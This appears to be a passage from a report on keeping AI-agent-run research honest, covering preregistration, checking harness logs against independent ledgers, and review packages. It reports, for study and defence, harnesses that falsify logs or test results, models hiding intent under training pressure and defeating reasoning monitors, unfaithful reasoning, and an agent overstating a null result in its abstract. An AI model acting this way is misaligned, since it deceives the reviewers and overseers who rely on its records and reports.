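According to Vaccaro, a plan is hardest to fix in advance when language models take the place of human participants. High costs limit how often researchers can vary an experiment on people, and in ordinary machine learning a shared test set and a standard score leave them fewer choices. These experiments have neither limit. The researcher chooses the model, the wording of the prompt, the randomness setting, what to do when the model refuses, and how to turn its answers into numbers. There is usually no test set to hold back, because the experiment is itself the evaluation.

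Vaccaro used anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it, to demonstrate the problem. The simulation covered 2,430 versions of the same experiment, one for each combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the true answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. For each version, Vaccaro computed an index that is zero when the anchor has no effect and typically between 0.3 and 0.6 for people. The index ranged from below zero, where the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1.

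A researcher could therefore pick versions that show human-like anchoring in three models from different companies and present this as a robust finding, while another could pick versions that show no anchoring. Some of the spread must reflect real differences between models and questions, and the simulation doesn't measure how often researchers select versions this way. But it does show that readers can infer little about the other 2,429 versions of such an experiment from a report of just one.

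Vaccaro's remedy is a preregistration template for these experiments. Besides the hypothesis and the statistical test, it asks for:

- the exact model version, the date of access, the settings, the limit on retries, and every prompt word for word
- how many prompts and models the researcher tried during development, and whether those trials influenced the hypothesis
- how the researcher will treat refusals and malformed answers, and which prompt and model will score the answers if an AI does the scoring
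- the full list of variants in any robustness check, with a promise to report all of them
- a statement that data collection hasn't begun.

The template also allows plans that branch. For example, a researcher can specify that the prompts will get 500 more tokens of context if pilot accuracy falls below 20%, and that the test will use harder items if it exceeds 90%. An autonomous loop could work under such a plan, since it may choose its next step based on the results as long as the rule for choosing was fixed in advance.

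The economist John Horton and colleagues have questioned whether preregistration has any point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap trials make preregistration necessary, because cost no longer limits the search for a result. Vaccaro compares them to reviews of published studies, which anyone can also redo at almost no cost, but for which researchers still set up a registry, PROSPERO.

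Horton's doubt is stronger than this reply suggests. An agent that explores first and then commits to setting 17 still faces a real test, because new seeds produce new results. But a language model set to its least random mode gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time. A researcher can try 50 prompts, find one that works, preregister it, and then run it again to get results they already know. Vaccaro's template asks the researcher to disclose the 50 prompts, but a dishonest one can leave them out. The signed statement that data collection hasn't begun would then be misleading, even if the official run came later.

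### Preregistering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues found a way to make the results impossible to know when the plan is fixed, at least for research that uses a language model as a measuring instrument. A study might use one to sort thousands of documents or to estimate calories from food diaries. The researcher develops the method on current models, preregisters it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs it on the first eligible model that a company releases. The researcher can't have tuned the prompts to that model, because nobody outside the company could use it when the plan was registered.

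The rule for eligible models has to be precise enough for a stranger to apply. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the model families, setting limits such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and deciding in advance what to do if a new family appears or a model gives too many unusable answers.

They tested the protocol on two tasks where they knew there was nothing to find. In one, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, before the public had capable language models, so the correct share of AI-written reviews was zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. The models should have picked the second day about half the time, but a researcher selling a diet programme would want them to pick it more often.

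Thomas and colleagues ran each task with 11 configurations, which differed in wording, worked examples, randomness and whether the model saw one item or ten at a time. They used 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A configuration counted as a successful "hack" of a model if it pushed the result at least three percentage points in the desired direction. They then checked whether the same configuration worked on the next model released.

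| Task | Hacks | Failed on the next model | Share blocked | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

A cunning researcher would do only slightly better. Thomas and colleagues simulated one who preregistered either the configuration with the largest false effect or the configuration that had fooled the most models so far, and the protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks. It blocked at least half when the eligible models all came from one company, though some of those samples were very small.

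The team also followed its own protocol. It preregistered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. Seven hacks had worked on GPT 5.4, the last model released before the preregistration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. The preregistration did not list GPT 5.4 as a pilot model, so the seven cases were not fully fixed in advance. This doesn't seem to have inflated the result, since the published scores show five hacks of the previous model, GPT 5.3, and all five failed on Grok 4.20.

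In the diary task, 27% of the hacks carried over to the next model, while 24% of all usable combinations of model and configuration (44 of 184) produced a false result. A researcher who searched on the old model therefore gained almost nothing on the new one, which is what the protocol is meant to achieve. In the review task, 26% of hacks carried over but only 12% of all combinations produced a false result, so the search still roughly doubled the chance of one.

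The low threshold for a hack also explains why many hacks got through. A model guessing at random on 100 pairs of diaries would reach 53% about three times in ten. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would require 59%. Only two of the 44 diary hacks reached that level, and neither reached it again on the next model. A researcher who used the protocol with an ordinary significance test should therefore see fewer false findings than these figures suggest, but the experiment contains too few strong hacks to estimate how many fewer.

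The protocol must also let true findings through. To test this, Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. Measurements with the next model confirmed these real effects about as often as a second measurement with the same model did.

As well as waiting for a new model, the researcher has to commit to a plan before testing it. Four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be hacked by at least one of the 11 configurations, so someone who waited for a new model and then searched through the configurations would probably find one that worked.

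The evidence covers two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each, and the protocol has limits that more data wouldn't remove. It can't be used to study one particular model, such as to find out whether Grok 4.20 shows anchoring. It also doesn't cover experiments like the test of setting 17, in which the language model runs the study but isn't the instrument. The wait for the next model, a median of about ten days between August 2025 and May 2026, is short for a person but long for an agent that finishes an experiment in minutes, so a loop could use the protocol only for its final claims. Employees of AI companies, and outsiders who test models before release, may also be able to try their prompts on the next model months before the public can.

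### Withheld data and public random numbers

Authors who can't wait for a new model can sometimes have an outside party, such as a conference or a data archive, withhold part of a dataset and run the committed analysis on it once. Zhou and Yu describe a study of government funding guidelines that also relied on unseen data. Its researchers had never read the documents from the final years, and they committed in advance to stopping the project if a check on those years failed. The check failed, and they withdrew the claim they had hoped to make.

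Withholding data works only if the outside party strictly limits the number of attempts, because an agent that could submit 1,000 versions would end up choosing among them by their results on the hidden data. The data also have to be new to the model.

For experiments that depend on chance, such as training an image classifier, authors can commit to random seeds that nobody can know in advance. Public services called randomness beacons broadcast a new, unpredictable number at regular intervals. The plan for setting 17 could state that its 40 seeds will come from hashing the plan together with the first number that a named beacon broadcasts after noon on 1 March. If the plan was timestamped that morning, the agent can't have tried those seeds beforehand. A replicator can recompute the seeds from the plan and the beacon's archive, then rerun a few of the 40 models to check the reported accuracies.

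Issuing new seeds after an agent files its plan stops it from choosing lucky seeds, but not from hiding failed plans. An agent that files 20 versions of its plan gets 20 sets of seeds and again has a 64% chance of a false success, so someone still has to count the plans. New seeds also don't help with a regression on an old survey, because the agent can work out the answer before it commits to a plan.

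## Who can confirm that the record of a run is true?

Each run record in the committed test of setting 17 contains the plan's hash, so readers can tell that the plan came first. But the harness writes the run records, including the hash. If it retrained three models that had scored badly and logged only the second attempts, the plan would still be unchanged and correctly dated, and the index would still list 40 planned runs.

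A commitment record can establish what the authors planned, but not what their software did. For many research agents, reviewers can't check what the software did, since most of the systems that Ding and colleagues examined release neither seeds nor traces. Even a full trace is produced by the harness itself, so it doesn't independently confirm what happened during the run.

### Logs that harnesses write about themselves

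In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who wasn't present during an agent's run can check the log afterwards. They first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but they write it themselves, and the other thirteen keep no such log.

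A language model did this audit and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that qualified. Human annotators rechecked other parts of the audit but not these verdicts. Claude Code isn't in the sample because its source code isn't public.

Any framework could easily add a hash chain to protect its log. Dai and colleagues tested this protection by adding a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and then modifying aider to write false logs. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The hash chain passed verification on all 28 runs because aider had computed the hashes from the false text.

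Logs can also be wrong without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. It lost replies this way, or for one similar reason, in 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though every log looked complete. Across 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 (9%) that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

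### Can a careful reader spot a false log?

Dai and colleagues gave logs from agents working on 14 software faults to three language models and a human panel. Eight of the faults were in small projects written for the study, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software. The models named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the log, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code.

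The readers were much worse at judging whether to believe the log. For this test, the researchers made one change to a copy of each of 115 logs. They removed an entry, rewrote one (for instance, turning a failed test into a passed one) or inserted one for an event that never happened. Each reader saw either the original or the altered copy of a log and judged whether someone had altered it.

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Clean logs called altered |
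|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 did best overall but missed half of the altered logs. Gemini caught more, but it also wrongly flagged two in five clean logs as altered. The researchers had deliberately made the alterations subtle, revising their method beforehand until a strong model could no longer tell the altered copies from the originals, even when shown both. Cruder changes would be easier to notice, and newer models may catch more. But if a harness drops a reply and the remaining text runs on smoothly, the log contains no sign of the omission for even a better model to detect.

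The models also overrated their evidence. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and state whether anything other than the agent's own words supported those answers. The share of answers they called supported was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. AI reviewers of research logs may likewise reach a sensible verdict but give the wrong grounds for it.

### Comparing two accounts

A harness can leave things out of its log, but it still has to call the model and run programs. Dai and colleagues use a separate recorder to capture both. All traffic to and from the model passes through a proxy that copies every request and reply. The recorder also notes every program that starts, its exit code (a number that shows whether it finished normally) and every file that changes. It keeps these records in its own ledger, which the harness can't write to.

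Simple software then splits the harness's log into small units, such as one message or one tool output, and compares the two accounts in both directions:

- If a unit is in the ledger but not in the log, the harness left it out.
- If a unit is in the log but not in the ledger, the harness invented it or changed its wording.

In the overnight search for a better setting, if the harness dropped the result for setting 23 from the log after the agent had read it, the first comparison would find that result in the ledger. If the harness added a result that the agent never received, the second comparison would find no match for it.

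The comparison caught all 28 of aider's false logs. Dai and colleagues then tested it on altered logs under progressively more realistic conditions.

| Test | Alterations found | Clean logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Logs that the team used to write the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| New logs, with some exemptions added after reading them | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 logs from three harnesses, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
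| Logs from two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The exemptions cover text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message. They made a large difference in the second test, where the comparison flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs under the exemptions the team had named beforehand. The result of 0 false alarms in 84 logs is much better evidence, because the team had fixed every exemption before those logs existed. Even so, if the logs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%.

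In the GPT-5.5 runs, the comparison also found replies that SWE-agent had lost on its own. It flagged 15 of the 19 affected logs, a lower rate than for the omissions that the team had inserted (29 of 30). The 52 of 56 in the last row also slightly overstates the detection rate, because it includes five omissions that the team found only after correcting the registered script. The script had found only three of the eight omissions in one harness's logs because it couldn't read their format properly.

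Keeping the ledger adds only about a millisecond to each model call and requires storing only slightly more data than the logs themselves.

### What the ledger misses

A harness could give the model false information as well as falsify the log. Dai and colleagues built one that replaced the output of a failed software test with a pass before the model saw it. The false result then entered the model's side of the ledger, so the two accounts matched. But the recorder had also saved the test program's exit code. Checking it revealed the substitution in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no false alarms in 14 runs without falsification.

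This protection is weaker for research because an exit code doesn't show whether a number is right. A training script that miscalculates accuracy still finishes normally. The ledger would show that the script ran and that the agent received an accuracy figure of 91%, but not that the figure was correct. Someone would have to check the code or recompute the figure from saved outputs.

The model side also lacks the final tool output of a run, because the harness never sends it back to the model. One of the two alterations that went undetected in the GPT-5.5 test changed a final tool output.

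The rules also miss false entries that copy genuine text. When the team gave a language model the rules and asked it to get a false entry past them, they caught all 65 attempts with new wording but passed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence, since the ledger did contain that sentence. A research harness could exploit the same gap by copying one good seed's result into the entries for four others. A stricter rule, which lets each ledger entry support only one log entry, stopped the next 50 attempts. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness, and 14 of the 21 when applied to the ledger as originally stored, with duplicates removed.

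Dai and colleagues registered 59 predictions for their later experiments and list every failure. Forty-five held, one held in part, eleven failed, and two depended on one of the failures. One failed prediction was that the stricter rule would cause at most one extra false alarm for each log format. Another was that at least half of the agents that received false test results would leave the bug unfixed, but 12 of 14 fixed it. The team also underestimated Claude Sonnet 5. When asked outright whether each log was faithful, it detected aider's invented sentence in all 14 logs that contained it, but it also called 5 of 13 faithful logs unfaithful.

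The study covers coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes. A research loop may run for days and start jobs on many machines, and each machine would need its own recorder. The study also assumes that whoever runs the recorder is honest. In a research project, the authors would normally run it.

### Who could keep the second record?

Authors who control both the log and the ledger could edit them to match, so an outsider has to hold at least one record of the run. Dai and colleagues tested one candidate, the company that serves the language model, by retrieving its stored copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte.

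Other organisations could keep a record too, though each would see a different part of the work.

| Record keeper | What it could see | What it would miss | What readers must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Every prompt and reply that passes through its service | Results that never reach the model, and work with other models | That it stores the copies unchanged and releases all of them |
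| Computing provider | Jobs, start times, processors and hours used | Whether the code was right, and runs on other machines | Its job records, and the authors' word that they used no other machines |
| Journal's server | Everything the agent does there | Everything the agent did elsewhere | The journal and its technical staff |
| Witness service | Hashes of log entries, and when they arrived | Events that the harness never logged, and whether the entries are true | That at least one witness is independent |

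The computing provider's bill might be enough to show that the original paper about setting 17 left out training runs. The paper describes one comparison, which took ten runs, while the bill would cover 400. If the agent trained all the models inside one long program, the job records would be less informative, but the billed hours would still be about 40 times what ten runs need.

The model provider's copies would explain the difference, because they would contain the script the agent wrote to test 40 settings and probably the results it read the next morning. Authors who download these copies and pass them on could leave some out, so a journal would need to get them directly from the provider. Authors may reasonably refuse to allow this if the same conversations contain unpublished ideas.

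The provider also isn't independent when an AI company's own agents do the research. If the authors run an open-weight model on their own machines, there may be no provider to confirm the log. Barnes recommends open-weight models because replicators can keep them, which makes a study easier to repeat, but using one can also make the study's log harder to confirm.

A journal could itself supply the sandbox and the recorder. That would be expensive for a week of exploration but more practical for a single committed test, such as the 40 models in the plan for setting 17.

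A witness service has access to much less information. The 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026) describes one that already serves more than 600 AI agents. A registry keeps each agent's log and signs a summary of it every five minutes. Independent witnesses check that each new summary extends the last one they saw, countersign it, and publish their signatures somewhere the registry can't write to. The registry then can't rewrite an old entry unless every witness helps conceal the change.

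The project states that a sealed entry may have been false when the agent wrote it. Its proposal is a draft by the group that runs the registry, and nobody else has yet built a working checker from the text. Two outside reviewers found that the project's own checker accepted signatures after verifying them with a key supplied in the file being checked. A forger could have made a key, signed a false history with it and sent both together, so readers need to get the key from another source.

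### Signed records and protected hardware

Several systems from 2026 sign an agent's log while the agent works. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a service signs each entry and immediately sends the signature to the user. If the service later changes the log, the user's signatures won't match. But the entries come from code attached to the harness, so if that code omits an event, the log will have a gap even though its signatures are valid.

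*Agentic process evidence* (2026) reduces this risk by keeping the log and the signing key away from any tool the agent can use. Its collector can take events from the harness or record model and tool calls through a proxy, as Dai's ledger does. A session that doesn't pass through the collector leaves no entry, and the paper warns against treating a missing entry as a pass. *NovaFabric* (2026) makes it possible to detect later edits to its records of calls and file changes, but it too requires readers to trust the software that captures them.

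A system can make omissions harder by limiting who can act. In *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), the completeness of the log depends on only one component, separate from the part that plans, holding the credentials needed to carry out actions. A laboratory could do something similar by letting only one logged account start jobs on its cluster.

Another kind of assurance can come from processors with a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement of which program it loaded. This could confirm that a training run used the released script even if the authors own the computer. Rhodes and Kang note that their execution certificates don't replace such hardware. Neither the certificates nor the hardware would show whether the script was correct, or whether the authors ran it 50 more times on another machine.

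### Claims that a record can settle

Because every record has gaps, reviewers need to know which records would settle a given claim. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) requires four things to be specified before anyone reads a log: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

Zhao invents the example of a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent keeps a log, an authorisation server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries. All three records agree for one email, but for another, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat while the server has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete for that period, this one email contradicts the claim. To support the claim, the firm would have to match every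 delivered email to an approval. If a needed record is missing and no violation has been found, the claim is undecidable.

The corresponding claim for a research paper would be "every training run in this project between 1 and 31 March appears in the run index". One job that appears in the computing provider's records but not in the index would contradict it. Supporting it is harder, because the authors would have to show that every run had to go through that provider. If they also had a fast computer in the office whose runs were not recorded by anyone outside, reviewers couldn't tell whether the claim was true, even if everything the authors submitted matched the provider's records.

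In that case, reviewers could still accept the narrower claim that the index contains every run on the provider's machines, and editors could decide whether that is enough for the paper.

### Why the agent's reasoning is weak evidence

Many traces include the model's reasoning, the text it writes to work through a problem before acting. Its explanation of why the agent dropped a run may not be what led to the decision. Even a perfect copy from the model provider shows only that the model wrote that explanation.

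Training can make a model's explanations less candid. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models for "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of their misbehaviour and led them to hide their intent. Someone who reads only such a model's reasoning could therefore overestimate how well the training had worked. OpenAI advised developers against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning.

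Google also avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, according to a passage from its safety report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The Argon model can still often defeat such monitoring when it has a reason to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks, according to thezvi's summary of the report.

Models can leave out what influenced them without any such penalty. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old, and requiring them to mention the hint is a strict test. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape a model's written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention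 it.

Reasoning can also mislead the checker. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in logs from an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. Exame reports that it missed 19% of the violating logs when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI didn't publish the number of logs or explain the difference. In other studies, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone didn't reveal. It makes sense for a reviewer to compare the actions with an outside record first, and then use the reasoning for leads. For example, if the agent wrote that it dropped run 31 because the disk was full, the reviewer can check the machine's error log to confirm that the disk was full.

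## How could commitment records be sent with a paper and used in its review?

Run records can inform peer review only if reviewers receive them in a usable form. Suppose the owners of the overnight agent want to submit the work on setting 17 to a conference. The agent has already tried 40 settings in 400 runs, and it now has a plan for one new test with 40 fresh models. Existing services support some of the steps between that plan and a published paper, but support for the other steps has only been proposed.

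### One submission, from plan to publication

The harness deposits the plan in a public registry before starting the runs. By the end, the run index has 441 rows: the 400 exploratory runs, the 40 planned runs and the repeat of run 31.

The authors list one deviation. An automatic update replaced a software library partway through, so the last 12 models (six with setting 17 and six with the default) used a newer version than planned. The authors record the date and that nobody had yet opened the results.

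The new test finds no improvement. Average accuracy with setting 17 is 0.04 percentage points higher than with the default (p = 0.41). But the agent's draft opens with the claim that setting 17 improves accuracy (p = 0.02) and mentions the new test only near the end. The claim map links that p value of 0.02 to ten exploratory runs, all of which predate the plan.

The authors upload the package with the manuscript, and a program checks it before reviewers open it. The plan's hash, its date and the number of runs all pass, but the program flags the 12 records whose software differs from the rest. It also flags the opening claim, because runs made before the plan can't count as a test of it.

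Ordinary software can't easily compare the wording of a plan with that of a paper. In *RegCheck*, Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source tool that uses a language model to make this comparison. They intend it for researchers, reviewers and editors in the social and medical sciences, and are still evaluating how well it works.

The reviewers then decide what the flags mean. They accept the library update because it affected both groups equally, and they ask the authors to rewrite the abstract around the new test. The published paper reports that the best of 40 settings failed its retest, and the authors release the package with the paper.

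*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour. Software would first check, in seconds, that every claim links to a valid experiment, and an AI agent would look for claims the evidence doesn't support. Another agent would rerun small versions of the main experiments without access to the reported results, so it couldn't copy them. People would then judge whether the work is new and important.

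| Step | Available now | Missing or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit the plan | Registries, timestamp services, code archives | A public count of every plan from one loop |
| Log the runs | Experiment trackers such as MLflow | An outside record that the conference can request |
| List deviations | Dated logs and amendments, as in *prereg* | A form that conferences share |
| Link claims to runs | Early software for research packages | A format that conferences accept |
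| Send the package | Supplementary files, links to archives | A place for the package in the submission form |
| Check order and completeness | Hash checkers, and RegCheck for comparing texts | Automatic checks by the conference |
| Judge the work | Ordinary peer review | Time and instructions for reading packages |
| Publish the records | Public archives such as Zenodo | A signed certificate of the checks that the package passed |

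### Fujimura's five runs

The fullest working example so far covers most of these steps, though no journal or conference took part. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) asked an AI agent to choose research questions within a broad area, societal problems that can be studied with open data. After 13 development runs, Fujimura froze the system and reported five consecutive runs, whatever their results.

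The research agent was OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, and it had 12 hours to produce each draft. It had to commit its plans to version control before running the experiments they covered. It also kept a timeline, a list of claims with the evidence for each, and a single command that regenerated the reported numbers without calling an AI model.

A reviewer from another model family, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, then received the draft and the records. It reran the study, checked that the plans came before the results, and wrote a review. This took 20 to 73 minutes per paper. The research agent had two hours to respond.

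The reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in all five drafts. It also made 40 criticisms, and the research agent fully adopted 29 and partly adopted the other 11. The main criticisms concerned interpretation. In run 017, for example, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates, and the draft left out planned conditions that had given different results.

The reviewer rated only one criticism as critical, and it concerned Run 018. The agent was testing whether satellite embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise satellite data about a place) help to match wetlands with similar flooding patterns. It had planned control tests with shuffled embeddings and other random seeds, and had written a rule for when to qualify its claim. The controls produced changes as large as those from the real embeddings, but the agent presented the improvement in the abstract without applying the rule.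 In the revised paper, it wrote that it had not established any gain from the embeddings.

The reviewer only had to compare the abstract with the rule already on file. Without that rule, the reviewer could still have called the abstract too strong, but the agent could have replied that this was a matter of judgement. The overstatement in the abstract is the same kind of fault as the opening claim about setting 17, and it occurred in a system whose instructions required honest reporting of failures.

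The plans covered only part of the work. The five final papers contain 83 claims, and the agent labelled 54 of them exploratory. The reruns used the agent's own code, so they could check the calculations but not whether the code measured the right thing. Nobody reviewed the final versions against the records.

Fujimura's preregistered plan was to count runs 015 to 019 and exclude the pilot, run 014. After seeing the results of three of the runs, Fujimura decided to count the pilot and skip run 019. The pilot had used identical instructions and models, a reasonable argument for including it, but Fujimura already knew how it had turned out. Fujimura reports the change as a deviation from the preregistration.

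The agent's records also contained errors. In three runs, the agent mistook an old message for a new one after software had condensed its conversation to save space, and it extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura therefore took all times from a second set of records kept by the agent managing the runs. That helped with accidental errors, but an outsider would still have to trust Fujimura, who ran both agents.

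The reviewer with the records rated every draft 5 out of 5 for verifiability. Two other models read only the final papers and gave lower averages, 4.3 from Gemini 4 Argon and 2.8 from Muse Wonder. The difference may not be due to the records, because the reviewers were different models and read different versions of the papers. Gemini and Muse Wonder also differed from each other by 1.5 points, about twice the gap between Gemini and the reviewer with the records. A fair test would give one model the same paper with and without the records, as Luo and colleagues did with their auditor.

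### Four ways to send the records

Authors can already send plans as supplementary files. *ContextEcho*, a study of how AI models' behaviour drifts during long coding sessions, has a repository with 15 planning documents and a list of their hashes. Reviewers can easily open supplementary files, but the files have no independent timestamp.

A link to a registry or archive solves the problem of dating a commitment record. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) describes an experiment with 60 separate training runs. Its plan, decision rules and list of code were deposited before the random seeds were generated, and Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, took snapshots. The plan said that the models would not be evaluated until all 60 had finished training, but the software evaluated each one as it finished. The researchers therefore saw outcomes before they corrected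 a mistake in a denominator and reached a verdict.

The paper discloses the early evaluations and reports no change to the protocol in response to the outcomes. But reviewers could not have learned of these evaluations from the archived plan. They would need run records, and some of this study's machine transcripts are missing.

A Registered Report for an agent's whole loop would let reviewers improve the rules before any results exist. They could approve the conditions under which the agent searches, picks a winner and tests it, since they couldn't approve 100 hypotheses a day. Fujimura's preregistration came close. It fixed the models, the time limits, the system's files (by hash) and the rule that every run would count, but no reviewers approved it in advance.

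*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes more detailed rules for auditing research agents. Before a run, the researchers register the task, tools, budget, baseline, selection rule, stopping rule and statistical analysis. The agent's selected result becomes final before anyone reveals its scores on hidden data. Each confirmatory audit, once started, uses up part of a fixed allowance for false positives, even if it crashes. If the researchers who reported setting 17 had an allowance of 5% and assigned 1% to each test, they could start only five tests, including any they abandoned.

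The proposal also requires the improvement to be large enough to matter:

LCB[μ(A\*) − μ(b)] ≥ δ

Here μ(A\*) is the average score of the selected method, μ(b) is the baseline's average, LCB is the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference, and δ is the smallest useful gain. If δ is 0.3 percentage points, setting 17 would fail with an estimated gain of 0.4 and an interval from 0.1 to 0.7.

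The main difficulty is that reviewers need weeks, while the agent can finish its work in one night. This kind of review therefore makes sense for a long project or an expensive final test.

The remaining option is a machine-readable package, with files in a fixed layout so that software can find the plan, the runs and the claims. Monperrus, in *Designing a Scientific System Ready for AI Generated Papers*, goes further by proposing a separate preprint server for AI-written work. Authors would have to name the AI system and the people who guided it, and software would check the evidence behind each claim.

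| Route | Status | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplementary files | Works now | Reviewers get them with the paper | No outside date, and limits on size |
| Registry or archive link | Works now | An outside date and a fixed copy | Usually covers the plan but not the runs |
| Registered Report for a loop | Proposal | Reviewers can correct the rules in time | Slow compared with the experiments |
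| Machine-readable package | Early software | Automatic checks | No format that conferences have agreed on |

These routes work best together. In setting 17, the researchers could register the plan, put the full records in an archive, and upload a small machine-readable index with the paper.

### Packaging formats

Small technical details can break an automatic check. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locks each plan under a Git tag, a named point in the project's history, and writes the plan's hash into the header of the same file. Software recomputes the hash whenever someone changes the project. But adding a hash to a file changes the file's hash, so the software must leave the right lines out of the calculation. A shared format would define such details for all projects.

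*Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) compares two existing general standards, W3C PROV and RO-Crate. W3C PROV is used to describe where data came from, and RO-Crate is used to package research files with a machine-readable description. The two can be used together because an RO-Crate can contain PROV descriptions.

PROV sorts what it describes into entities, activities and agents. In the work on setting 17, the file of accuracy scores would be an entity, the training run that produced it an activity, and the harness an agent. A reader could follow these links from a number in the paper to the run behind it. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) points out that earlier extensions of PROV to software agents predate today's AI agents and lack concepts that today's agents need. It adds AI agents' interactions to the description of a workflow.

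A version of RO-Crate for workflow runs packages the history of a run with its inputs, outputs and code. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) reports that several workflow systems already support it. This is the most mature option for the run records. But a package that contains only the ten runs for setting 17 could still be valid, because the format doesn't show whether the authors left out the other 390.

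Liu and colleagues designed the Agent-Native Research Artifact, a format for AI readers. One folder holds the claims, each with a statement of what would disprove it and a link to its evidence. Others hold the code, the raw results and a tree of everything the researchers tried, including dead ends. The 39 losing settings would appear in that tree. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) adds checks that a computer can run. The claim about setting 17 could come with a program that recalculates the p value from the 40 planned runs and fails if that value is 0.05 or more.

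In Liu and colleagues' tests, AI agents answered 93.7% of 450 questions about research projects correctly from these packages, compared with 72.4% from the usual paper and code. Much of that gain comes from extra information, because the team built the packages partly from expert checklists and logs of failed attempts that the other agents didn't have. The gap was much smaller, 96.7% against 89.8%, on questions about published papers that the paper could answer. The failure logs may be exactly what reviewers need, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether the folder layout helps.

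PRML is a much smaller project that covers only the plan. Its developer describes it on Manifund, a site where people raise money for charitable projects. Before a test, the user fills in nine fields in a standard file, and the software hashes the file and gets an outside timestamp. Afterwards, anyone can run an offline checker, which returns PASS, FAIL or TAMPERED. PRML has versions in four programming languages and connects to several evaluation tools, including MLflow.

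PRML can't yet link a plan to evidence from the run that tested it, which is the feature reviewers of agent research need most. The developer wants $13,000 to build this link. The developer also puts adoption of checkable commitments at "close to zero", citing a survey of 635 AI benchmarks, none of which had an entry in the preregistration field.

The developer will put the project into maintenance mode if, by 1 February 2027, nobody requires a PRML receipt, pays for work that uses one or builds the format into their own framework. The funding page originally gave the deadline as 1 December 2026, and a dated correction explains the change. One company that tests AI systems told the developer that its own assessment plans already fix the criteria in advance. That is a fair objection where clients trust the company, but outside readers who can't see the plans have no way to check this.

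### Anonymity, confidentiality and reviewers' time

Anonymizing a plan for double-blind review can make it fail its hash check. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that its team replaced the authors' names with a placeholder in the review copies of its plans, and 6 of the 15 documents then failed the check because the hashes belonged to the originals. All 15 originals pass, and the team included them in the public release. During review, though, a reviewer can't tell whether a document failed because the team removed a name or because it changed a hypothesis.

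Authors can avoid this by putting their names in a separate file with its own hash. They also need to keep names out of the run records from the start, since a file path often includes the username of whoever launched the run. If it's too late for that, an editor who knows who the authors are can check the originals and tell the reviewers that they match.

Authors who have published only the hash of a confidential plan can show the plan itself to the reviewers alone. A company that won't reveal its 39 losing settings could hide their values but keep their rows in the index, so that reviewers could still count the tests. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026), which presents a format for saving an entire AI research session, cites a similar proposal, in which each event keeps its identity when someone removes its contents.

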